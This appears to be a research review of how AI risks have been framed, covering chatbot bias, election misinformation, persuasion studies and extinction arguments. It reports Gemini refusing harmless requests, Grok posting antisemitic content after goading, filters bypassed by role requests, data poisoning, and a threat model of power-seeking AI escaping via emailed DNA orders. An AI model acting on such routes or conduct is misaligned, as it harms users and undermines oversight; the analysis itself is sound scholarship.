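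The code is better evidence of bias than Vock's example. Vock asked the chatbot to write as a racist, so the result mainly shows that the filters were easy to get around. With the code, nobody had asked for a prejudiced answer, although a request to judge scientists by race and gender already assumes that these matter.

### How skewed text leads to disputed answers

Suppose that, in the training text, 80 of every 100 sentences that mention an engineer and then use "he" or "she" use "he".

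1. After the first stage of training, the model gives "he" a probability of about 0.8 in such sentences.
2. When the model writes, its output depends on how the software picks words. If it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, about 80 engineers in 100 will be men. If it always takes the likeliest word, all 100 will be, and the output will be more skewed than the text.
3. In the second stage, reviewers rate sample answers according to the company's guidelines. If they mark down stereotypes, the share of men falls.
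4. The model extends what it learned from these ratings to requests that no reviewer ever saw, and it may extend it too far.
5. The company can also add a system prompt, a set of written instructions that accompanies every conversation.

The third step requires a target, which can't be found in the text. The chatbot could describe half of engineers as women, match the share in the actual workforce, or avoid pronouns altogether. People who prefer one of these targets can reasonably describe the others as biased. Removing the prejudice from the text beforehand would avoid some of this disagreement, but Kanta Dihal, a Cambridge researcher whom Vock interviewed, said that human filtering on that scale would be enormously expensive. Filtering would also require someone to decide what counts as prejudice.

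OpenAI's *How should AI systems behave, and who should decide?* (2023) describes guidelines under which reviewers should not favour any political group, and calls any biases that emerge anyway "bugs, not features". According to Fortune (2023), the guidelines let ChatGPT supply an argument for using more fossil fuels but said it should not argue for genocide in its own voice. Few people would object to either rule, but they would probably disagree more about the many subjects between these two cases.

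### ChatGPT and the charge of "wokeness"

The conservative complaint about bias began to spread quickly in January 2023 with National Review's *ChatGPT Goes Woke*. Its writer found that ChatGPT would not write a story in which Donald Trump beat Joe Biden in 2020, but readily wrote one in which Hillary Clinton beat Trump. It also declined to write about how Biden was corrupt, but did so when asked about Trump. The writer stressed that the complaint was about the double standard, not whether the rejected stories were true.

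In early February, a tweet about a similar test, in which ChatGPT would write a poem praising Biden but not one praising Trump, drew 29 million views. Hot Air's *MSNBC denies ChatGPT's wokeness* (2023) gave another widely shared example, a hypothetical in which the chatbot would let a nuclear bomb kill millions rather than utter the racial slur that would defuse it.

Semafor's *ChatGPT's creators can't figure out why it won't talk about Trump* (2023) distinguished the accusation that OpenAI's staff had deliberately blocked some requests from the accusation that they had programmed the remaining answers to lean left. People at OpenAI told Semafor that there was no rule about Trump. Reviewers may have marked down inflammatory answers of every kind, and because so much online writing about Trump is inflammatory, the model may have learned to avoid him. That would answer the accusation of intent,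 but a user who asked for poems praising Trump and Biden would still have got only the one about Biden.

Left-leaning writers mostly disputed how much the chatbot's alleged left-wing bias mattered. National Review quoted a Vice headline about conservatives "panicking", with a subtitle acknowledging that all AI systems carry biases and describing this one as far from the most dangerous. It also quoted the editor of Current Affairs, who told conservatives that they were wrong and the chatbot wasn't left-wing. Not everyone published on the right agreed with the charge of bias. In July, a self-described sceptic examined it in The American Mind's *ChatGPT Isn't "Woke"* (2023).

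The viral tests were weak measurements. Chatbots pick words partly at random, and OpenAI kept changing ChatGPT, so one attempt at each request cannot show whether a result reflects a stable pattern or chance. The lab-coat lyrics have the same limitation.

### Gemini's images

Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people in February 2024, about three weeks after launching it. Users had received pictures of black founding fathers, a female pope and a dark-skinned German soldier of the Nazi era, according to NPR's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024). The tool also refused many requests for pictures of white people. Fox Business' *Google admits its Gemini AI 'got it wrong'* describes tests by Fox journalists in which Gemini answered that a picture of a white person would reinforce "harmful stereotypes".

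Google had been trying to correct an older bias. Many image collections show mostly white people, or mostly male doctors, and a model trained on them will produce similar images. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the tool to show a range of people but had not accounted for requests where that makes no sense. The tool had also become so cautious that it treated harmless requests as sensitive. The Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI* suggests, though its author could not be certain, that software was rewriting users' requests before they reached the image model, a fix that is brittle but cheaper than retraining.

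Few people defended the pictures, and nearly everyone blamed Google, but for different faults. Townhall's *Woke Google AI Erases U.S. History* (2024) treated them as proof of how "ultra-woke" the company was. Mind Matters (2024) quoted a former Google researcher who called the model "just a reflection of the people who trained it". Brown (2024), in the libertarian magazine Reason, saw the controversy as being about the "woke humans" who make AI and hardly about AI itself. While these critics wanted less AI ethics work, Margaret Mitchell, writing in Time, wanted more of it, done better. She argued that Google had applied AI ethics badly, and that specialists with real influence would have foreseen requests for historical scenes.

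Google's explanation partly supports both. The company did choose to make its pictures more diverse, and it probably never meant to include 18th-century politicians.

### Grok's posts

Elon Musk had often complained that Grok, his company xAI's chatbot, was too "woke". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports, for example, that Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it answered, correctly according to NPR, that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. In early July 2025, xAI told Grok in its system prompt to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided they were well substantiated. On 8 July, Grok posted stereotypes about people with Jewish surnames, called itself "MechaHitler" and named Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate".

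The company blamed a software update that brought back outdated instructions for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Musk also said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", much as Microsoft had blamed Tay's users, and neo-Nazi accounts had in fact goaded Grok. On 12 July, Musk wrote that several hours of work on the system prompt had not solved the problem because of "too much garbage" in the underlying model, as Maginative (2025) reported. Bender and colleagues had made a similar argument four years earlier.

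Outlets on the left and right condemned the posts but attributed them to different causes. *Elon Musk's AI chatbot spouts pro-Hitler content on X* (Barber, 2025), published on a British left-wing site, opened with Musk's complaints about wokeness. The Intercept (2025) presented Grok as the latest in a line of bigoted chatbots that began with Tay, and quoted a campaigner who feared that the same biases would lead to "life-altering errors" in medicine or the courts. Fox Business' *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, goes on antisemitic tirade* quoted the posts at length and stressed that xAI had acted swiftly, but did not mention the new instruction. The Post Millennial (2025), a conservative site, led with the apology and the faulty update.

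Conservative outlets had focused on the people in charge of Gemini rather than the technical explanation, and left-wing outlets later did the same with Grok. A handful of articles can illustrate this reversal but not establish it.

Lawmakers held xAI responsible for its testing. In May 2025, after Grok cast doubt on the Holocaust and brought up "white genocide" in South Africa, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and promised new checks. *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), from Senator Hickenlooper's office, asks what those checks were and whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs.

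### Measuring political slant

Researchers have tried to find out how chatbots answer political questions on average, either by showing people the chatbots' answers or by giving the chatbots questionnaires.

Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports a study in which 10,007 Americans judged anonymous answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. They rated OpenAI's models the most slanted and Google's the most neutral, a year after the episode with the images. A simple instruction to be neutral reduced the perceived slant.

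Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, asked 7,434 Americans to rate answers on 20 divisive issues such as abortion and gun control. The questions came from Reddit posts, some calm and some angry. Each participant gave their own position on an issue, then read one answer without knowing which model wrote it. The researchers define a neutral answer as one that both sides approve of equally and as much as possible. The table shows average approval on a scale from 0 to 1.

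| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| GPT, told to give each side a paragraph | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Grok came close to a tie because its liberal leaning on some issues, such as abortion, offset its conservative leaning on others, such as deportation. The other models were not liberal on every issue, and most of them pleased conservatives more than liberals on school vouchers.

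The main objection to such ratings is that they measure approval rather than accuracy. A correct answer can annoy one side, as Grok's answer about political violence annoyed Musk. Stray and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing disputes about values rather than facts, but they still measured which answers Americans liked.

Many studies test chatbots with questionnaires such as the Political Compass, but people rarely make a chatbot choose from fixed answers in ordinary use. Kamal, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* that merely rephrasing the prompt could change a model's score significantly.

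*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested whether models' questionnaire answers predict their decisions. On a Swiss voting questionnaire, 66 models mostly agreed more with left-wing parties than with right-wing ones. Barmettler then gave leading models official summaries of 48 real referendums and asked for a yes or no. In this test, five of the eight models analysed agreed most with the main centre party. Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, whether progressive or conservative.

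Some of this centrism may come from memorization. The referendums took place between March 2021 and March 2026, so models could have seen many of the results in training, and GPT-5.4 matched the outcome 97.9 percent of the time. Still, the two tests gave different results for the same models. The evidence supports the claim that most leading chatbots' default answers please American liberals more, but it doesn't show that the chatbots would side with the left on an actual decision.

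### Whether the discrimination framing faded

The available counts don't show whether the discrimination framing faded. Bias ranked first in Nguyen and Hekman's study of the years before ChatGPT, and the category of discrimination and toxicity ranked third in Allaham and colleagues' study of 2022 to 2024. But the two categories ranked above it were socioeconomic harm, which was not on Nguyen and Hekman's list, and misuse, which was much broader than in their study. The lower rank may therefore be due more to the change in categories than to any loss of interest.

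The number of articles about bias could have grown even if their share of AI coverage shrank. Ryazanov and colleagues measured 6.4-fold growth in AI coverage, so the share about bias would have had to fall by more than about 84 percent for the number of such articles to fall.

The discrimination framing therefore probably persisted as other framings grew, and Grok's posts brought it back to the front pages in 2025. By then, people also used the word "bias" to complain about "woke" chatbots. The White House backed this newer complaint in the same month as Grok's posts, when it ordered government contractors to supply "ideologically neutral" AI.

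## False information and elections

In the years after ChatGPT's launch, "misinformation" became a common name for two different problems: hallucination, where a chatbot is wrong but nobody intends to mislead, and disinformation, where a person uses AI to deceive others. Commentators usually blame hallucination on developers or careless users, and ask for more accurate products or more checking. They blame disinformation on propagandists, and propose detection, labelling and prosecution.

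### Why language models state falsehoods fluently

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Models learn spelling and grammar almost perfectly because their patterns recur constantly in the training text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so other people's birthdays don't help a model work out Kalai's. If his appears in the training text once or never, the model has little basis for predicting it, but it has learned what a sentence about a birthday looks like, so it produces a well-formed one with a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on the rate of such errors after the first stage of training. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model should get at least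 about 20 percent of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

The second stage of training could teach a model to say "I don't know". But most of the tests that developers compete on give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 25 percent chance of being right therefore scores 0.25 points on average by guessing and 0 by abstaining. If tests deducted a point for a wrong answer, guessing would score 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average, and abstaining would be better. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change the scoring of the main tests, because adding a few separate tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

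Other researchers are more pessimistic. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a proof that no language model can be right about every possible input. The proof doesn't establish how often a model must be wrong on questions people actually ask, and the paper also cites evidence that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty.

### Galactica, Bard and the invented court cases

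Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on scientific papers and reference works, on 15 November 2022, two weeks before ChatGPT. Meta said the model could summarise research and write encyclopedia articles. Users soon got it to produce a history of bears in space, presented as fact, and citations to papers that did not exist. Meta took down the public demonstration after three days. ChatGPT also made up facts and citations, but it stayed online. This may be partly because Meta had presented Galactica as a tool for science, where an invented citation defeats the purpose, while OpenAI had warned at launch that ChatGPT could give plausible but incorrect answers.

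In a February 2023 advertisement for Google's new chatbot, Bard, the program said that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. In fact, astronomers using a telescope in Chile had done so in 2004. Reuters reported the mistake on 8 February, and the market value of Google's parent company, Alphabet, fell by about $100 billion that day. The error was probably not the only reason for the fall, since investors were also comparing Google with Microsoft, which had just presented its own chatbot. Much of the coverage treated the error as a setback in a commercial race, and hardly anyone had been harmed by believing the false claim.

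Mata v. Avianca had clearer victims. Roberto Mata had sued the airline, saying a metal serving cart injured his knee on a flight. One of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, used ChatGPT for research, and the resulting filing cited six court decisions that did not exist. Avianca's lawyers could not find them. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, it answered that it was. On 22 June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000 and ordered them to write to the judges whose names appeared on the fake opinions.

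Castel blamed the lawyers rather than OpenAI. He wrote that there was nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool, and he gave much weight to the lawyers' decision to stand by the fake opinions after the court questioned them. Reporters had held the companies behind Galactica and Bard responsible for their products' mistakes, but here the cause was a professional's failure to check, which suggests a much easier remedy.

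### Forecasts for the 2024 elections

In January 2024, the World Economic Forum, which runs the annual Davos meeting, published a ranking of global risks based on a survey of about 1,500 experts. Misinformation and disinformation ranked first among risks for the next two years. The ranking measured what these experts feared, and the category covered all false information, whether people or AI produced it. But the Forum explicitly linked it to AI, which it said was "amplifying manipulated and distorted information that could destabilize societies".

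Less than two weeks later, voters in New Hampshire received calls that imitated President Biden's voice and urged them not to vote in the state's primary. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a street magician from New Orleans had made the recording in 20 minutes for $1, on behalf of a political consultant. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million. He also faced criminal charges in New Hampshire, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025. Biden won the primary easily as a write-in candidate.

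The call played a recording of a cloned voice and could not respond to the people who answered, but it seemed to confirm the forecasts. Similar worries appeared in polls, state laws on deepfakes and AI companies' election policies. Much of the alarm about AI and the 2024 elections concerned voice cloning and similar tools. Chatbots mattered mainly as a cheap way to write large amounts of propaganda, or as a source of wrong answers about how and where to vote.

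### What reviewers found

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, followed the elections. Its May 2024 study found signs of AI interference in only 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, TechInformed reported. Each election with any such sign counts equally in this total, whether it had one crude fake or hundreds of convincing ones.

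The centre published its final report of the year after the American vote. Its earlier studies, in places from Britain to Taiwan, had found "no evidence that AI-enabled disinformation had measurably altered an election result", as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. It found far more viral AI disinformation in the United States, though still a moderate amount. DIGIT reported that the examples included bot farms that imitated American voters. The researchers again found no measurable effect on the result.

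Before the 2024 elections, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predicted that AI would not cause a wave of effective misinformation. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, they checked this prediction against every case in Wired magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections worldwide. They asked whether each case was meant to deceive and, if so, how much it would have cost to make something similar without AI.

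- In 39 of the 78 cases they found no intent to deceive. Candidates translated their speeches, for example, and Venezuelan journalists used AI presenters to avoid retaliation by the government.
- Each of the other 39 could have been made without AI for a few hundred dollars at most, by hiring a video editor or a voice actor.

The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, found that "cheap fakes" appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content in the misinformation it counted about the US election. Cheap fakes are made without AI. In one example, a video of Kamala Harris was slowed down so that she seemed to slur her words.

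Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that a lack of supply was never what limited political misinformation. Most people who share political falsehoods already agree with the message, so they don't need a convincing fake, and people who disagree will distrust even a good one. AI makes false content cheaper to produce, but it doesn't make it cheaper to distribute to people who would believe it.

The count has some weaknesses. Some of the 78 cases were chatbots that answered voters' questions wrongly, not deepfakes. A database of publicly reported cases will also miss deception that nobody noticed and messages in private groups. And the cost of one imitation matters less if someone wants a thousand different ones. Still, the German Marshall Fund's separate list contained only 133 entries over a longer period, so the low total does not seem to be specific to Wired's database.

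*Generative Propaganda* (2025) explains the lack of deceptive fakes differently. It found that influencers, political consultants and others who made propaganda with AI often made the use of AI obvious to limit their legal and reputational risks. If so, a change in the law or in social norms could make deception more common even if the technology and the audience stayed the same.

### Effects that an election result would not show

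The usual reply to these reviews is that election results are a crude measure of harm. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so polls could not detect a fake that moved half a percent of voters, though that shift could decide a close race. Requiring a measurable effect on the result is therefore a demanding test, which most ordinary campaign advertising would also fail.

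Some of the feared effects would not show up in votes. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves warn of the "liar's dividend", where a politician dismisses a real and embarrassing recording as AI-generated. A researcher interviewed by PolitiFact thought that deepfakes had helped stir up hostility between parties, even though AI had not driven the two main falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks, one about immigrants eating pets and the other about federal hurricane relief. Sam Stockwell, the lead author of the Turing Institute's report, found the lack of evidence reassuring but said "there can be no complacency", according to National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute urges action after widespread election disinformation campaigns*. *Lessons Learned* (Stockwell, 2025) describes the report's call for social media platforms to give researchers data on disinformation campaigns, which would make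 some of these effects easier to study.

This reply is reasonable but hard to refute, because trust in news and politics has many causes, and a decline would look much the same whether or not deepfakes caused it. The Turing Institute's researchers also worried that hype about AI threats was itself eroding trust.

By 2025 the two meanings of misinformation, deliberate deception and chatbot error, had begun to overlap. CETaS's review of that year's elections covered financial scams and attempts to lower turnout, but also "data poisoning", where propagandists publish false text so that chatbots will repeat it. The user then receives a deliberate falsehood through a chatbot's error.

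### Chatbots as a source of news

As more people asked chatbots about current events, broadcasters began to test the answers. The BBC published a first study in February 2025. In October, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, published a much larger one, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 organisations from 18 countries asked the free versions of four chatbots the same 30 questions in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?", and the researchers did not choose them to provoke mistakes.

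In all, 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They judged accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the chatbot had added its own opinions to the broadcaster's reporting. An accuracy problem counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

| Chatbot | Any significant issue (%) | Significant sourcing issue (%) |
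| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini | 76 | 72 |
| ChatGPT | 36 | 24 |
| Copilot | 37 | 15 |
| Perplexity | 30 | 15 |
| All four | 45 | 31 |

One of Gemini's answers to "Did Elon Musk do a Nazi salute?" quoted a lewd joke from a satirical radio programme as if it were news. It attributed the joke to Radio France and linked to an unrelated video from a British newspaper.

The EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) gives a headline misrepresentation rate of 45 percent. This overstates what the study found, because it counts answers that were entirely true but had missing or unsuitable links. Twenty percent of answers had significant accuracy problems. Without Gemini, the 45 percent figure would fall to about 34 percent. Every question also began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, which may well have made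 chatbots more likely to attribute claims to a broadcaster that had not reported them.

The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they compete with chatbots for readers and want regulators to act. They did not apply the same ratings to their own articles, so the study doesn't show how chatbots compare with journalists. Even so, a serious inaccuracy in one of every five answers to ordinary questions is a poor record, and the ratings came from many separate newsrooms. In the BBC's figures, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51 percent in its first study to 37 percent in the second.

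The EBU's deputy director general said that such failings endanger public trust, but the study did not measure trust. The report does cite a BBC survey in which 42 percent of British adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its work contained errors, but what people say they would do is weak evidence of what they will do. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that trust in news fell to 37 percent while the use of chatbots for news rose to 10 percent. These figures are also weak evidence, because the two trends may not be connected.

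Chatbots also became more willing to answer. According to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, found that leading chatbots repeated false claims on controversial news topics in 18 percent of its tests in August 2024 and 35 percent a year later. Over the same period, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 31 percent to zero. The end of refusals may explain about half of the increase in false claims. In August 2024, the chatbots answered 69 percent of the questions, and about 26 percent of those answers were false. At that error rate, answering every question would have raised the overall figure from 18 to 26 percent.

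Tests in 2026 gave mixed results, partly because they measured different things. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test, run with NewsGuard, that used 30 questions based on false stories from China, Iran and Russia. Six chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers, while search engines failed in 18 of 120, according to Abu-Fadel's *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (2026). But Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports a study by the company Forum AI in which nearly 36 percent of answers about elections contained a factual error.

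Recognising a well-known falsehood is presumably easier than getting every detail of an answer right, and the results in Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* are consistent with this. The British fact-checking charity asked several chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. None repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive political questions, but some presented outdated rules as current or applied rules from one part of the UK to the whole country.

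### Experiments on political persuasion

In December 2025, Nature and Science published large experiments on whether chatbots can change people's political views. In the Nature study, 2,306 Americans said how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris before the 2024 election, then talked with a chatbot that argued for one of them and was instructed to be respectful and stick to facts. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that three rounds of messages moved support towards the chatbot's candidate by about 2 to 3 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and that roughly a third of the effect remained a month later. The chatbots moved their candidate's opponents more than existing supporters. The researchers also found effects in Canada and Poland, and double-digit effects in a Massachusetts referendum on psychedelic drugs.

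A 3-point shift does not mean that 3 percent of voters changed sides, because someone who moves from 20 to 23 on a scale of support for Trump will still vote for Harris. But *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* notes in its abstract that the effects were larger than those of typical video advertisements.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a study in *Science*, examined what makes a chatbot persuasive. The researchers ran more than 91,000 conversations between British adults and 19 language models on 707 political issues, then compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

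Giving the models personal information about users added less than half a point on average, although many people had feared that chatbots would tailor their arguments to each user's personality and circumstances. Telling the models to use facts and evidence helped much more, raising the average effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Moral appeals tailored to the listener's values did worse than a simple instruction to be persuasive. Further training also mattered, and two versions of GPT-4o released seven months apart differed by about 3.5 points.

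The methods that made chatbots more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A program that the researchers had validated against professional fact-checkers rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate. It rated 62 percent of the newer GPT-4o's claims as accurate when the model was told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a chatbot using the most persuasive combination of methods they could design would shift opinion by 15.9 points and make about 22 checkable claims per conversation, 30 percent of them inaccurate.

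The falsehoods do not seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, its claims became slightly less accurate but no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues think the inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of making so many claims. If so, a campaign could spread false information with a chatbot without asking it to lie. In the Nature study, chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, although all the chatbots had been told to be truthful.

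Studies disagree about how much conversation adds to AI's persuasiveness. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither interactive nor personally tailored messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that tailoring had little effect, but in their study a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. A follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found that AI was more persuasive than a group of elite competitive debaters that included four world champions.

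These results are compatible with the quiet elections of 2024, because the effect on an electorate also depends on how many people have such conversations. If 1 percent of voters had one and moved by 3 points, average support would move by 0.03 points. Participants in both studies talked to a chatbot as part of an experiment, and those in the Nature study knew it would try to persuade them. Ordinary voters can end the chat, and they also hear from the other side. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, fact-heavy political argument with a chatbot outside a survey.

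## Extinction and loss of control

The extinction framing presents AI chiefly as a possible cause of human extinction or permanent loss of human control. It concerned systems that nobody had built yet, while complaints about bias and false information mostly concerned things that chatbots, or people using them, had already done. Before 2023, a small group of researchers, philosophers and online writers took the idea most seriously. Many of them were connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Within ten weeks in spring 2023, the idea reached the White House press room, the front pages and the heads of the leading AI companies.

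### From the pause letter to the extinction statement

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* is dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model, and became public about a week later. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. They criticized an "out-of-control race" between companies and asked whether people should let machines flood the news with propaganda, take every job, or eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us".

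The letter therefore covered both immediate harms and loss of control, but it did not contain the word "extinction". One footnote cites the "Stochastic Parrots" paper alongside books about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

The letter made news because it had famous signatories and a specific demand. Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March that more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited computer scientists, also signed. Two days later, the Future of Life Institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research or the withdrawal of existing products.

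Eliezer Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for far too little. He worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit, and had warned about superhuman AI for about twenty years. In an article for Time on 29 March, he wrote that the most likely result of building such an AI under anything like current conditions was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for militaries. He argued that governments that agreed to it should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country that had not signed.

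Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes. Yudkowsky replied that he meant conventional strikes, but that governments should accept some risk of nuclear retaliation. People who shared his general concern were also divided. In a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter wrote that the plan made sense for someone who put the chance of doom above 99 percent, but was "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20 percent. Others praised his honesty or worried that he would alienate potential allies. One commenter shared the article with four friends outside the movement. One couldn't see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but still favoured slowing down because experts were worried.

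A reporter raised the article at a White House briefing within a day. According to the transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), the reporter read out Yudkowsky's prediction, to laughter, and added, "It sounds crazy. But is it?" Jean-Pierre answered that the administration had a "comprehensive process in place". The reporter then asked whether President Biden was worried that AI could become self-aware. Yudkowsky had written that the danger did not depend on consciousness, so this question was about a different fear more familiar from films.

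On 1 May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google. He had won a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for his research on neural networks, the technology behind modern chatbots. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said that some of the dangers of chatbots were "quite scary" and that chatbots might soon be more intelligent than people.

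Hinton's own account of leaving Google was less dramatic than the obvious news story of an inventor who regretted his invention. He said that his age, 75, was part of why he left, and that in the short term he expected AI to do much more good than harm. He also opposed a pause, partly because China would "just get a big lead". DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes him denying that he left to criticise Google, which he thought had "acted very responsibly".

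On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed it, according to *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) notes that no leaders from Meta signed.

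The organisers first showed the statement to a few well-known experts, and it then spread to staff at the companies. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told the New York Times that he had kept it to 22 words because a "menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. He called it a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had voiced such fears only in private. In Entman's terms, the statement defined a problem but gave no cause and almost no remedy, so people who disagreed about causes and remedies could sign it.

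That left journalists to fill in the rest. A week later, the Columbia Journalism Review interviewed John Mecklin, the editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, for its *Q&A* (2023) about AI as an "existential story". In June, Time put "The End of Humanity" on its cover, with the letters A and I highlighted. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* recalls that cover and criticizes the media for rarely explaining how much the debate owed to the effective altruists and a related online community, the rationalists.

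The idea had hardly changed in those ten weeks, but it had new endorsers. Reporters could dismiss Yudkowsky as an outsider, but not Hinton, and they could hardly ignore company heads who said their own industry might kill everyone. ChatGPT probably mattered too, because millions of readers had used it by then, which made the subject seem less remote.

### The argument for extinction risk

People who expect extinction argue roughly as follows. Companies are trying to build systems more intelligent than people, and might succeed without noticing. Nobody can read a trained system's aims from the numbers inside it or reliably choose those aims. Almost any aim is easier to achieve with more power, so a capable system may seek power as a "sub-goal", a possibility Hinton described to the BBC. A system that did not care about people could kill them without hating them, if it had another use for the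 resources they depend on or the atoms in their bodies. People would lose any conflict with it for the same reason that a child loses to the best chess program. Confining it to computers would not protect people for long, because some laboratories make proteins from DNA sequences that customers email them. Engineers normally learn from failures, but they could not learn from this one because nobody would survive it.

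The argument that AI could cause human extinction is only as strong as its weakest step. Hinton called AI systems seeking power "a kind of worst-case scenario", while Yudkowsky, writing in Time, considered everyone's death the obvious outcome. Someone could accept that capable systems will seek power, yet think that training can make them care enough about people. The main disagreement may be about whether engineers would get a second attempt if they failed. If weaker systems misbehave in similar ways first, engineers can learn from them. Yudkowsky doubts that those lessons would apply to a system that could defeat its makers.

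### The main objections, and a reply

Many critics called the risk speculative. A June 2023 editorial in Nature said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Roose mentioned sceptics who thought the technology too immature to pose an existential threat, and noted that researchers sometimes did not explain how a catastrophe would happen. The immaturity objection has weakened as models have improved. The lack of an explanation is a better objection, though Yudkowsky would answer that someone who loses to a chess program can't predict which moves will beat them.

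*AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the warnings with predicted catastrophes that never came. In the early 1970s, for example, some writers thought the Earth could not support four billion people, and it now has eight billion. The record of such forecasts is a reason for caution, but the article lists only the ones that failed. One of its examples is also doubtful, a 2019 prediction that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, which it contrasts with Covid-19's seven million deaths. That figure includes only confirmed deaths, and the World Health Organization estimated about 15 million excess deaths in the first two years alone.

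The philosopher Huw Price (2024) replied to Nature's editors in *Big bang, low bar*, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that cold weather could make its seals fail. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the real risk at about one in 100.

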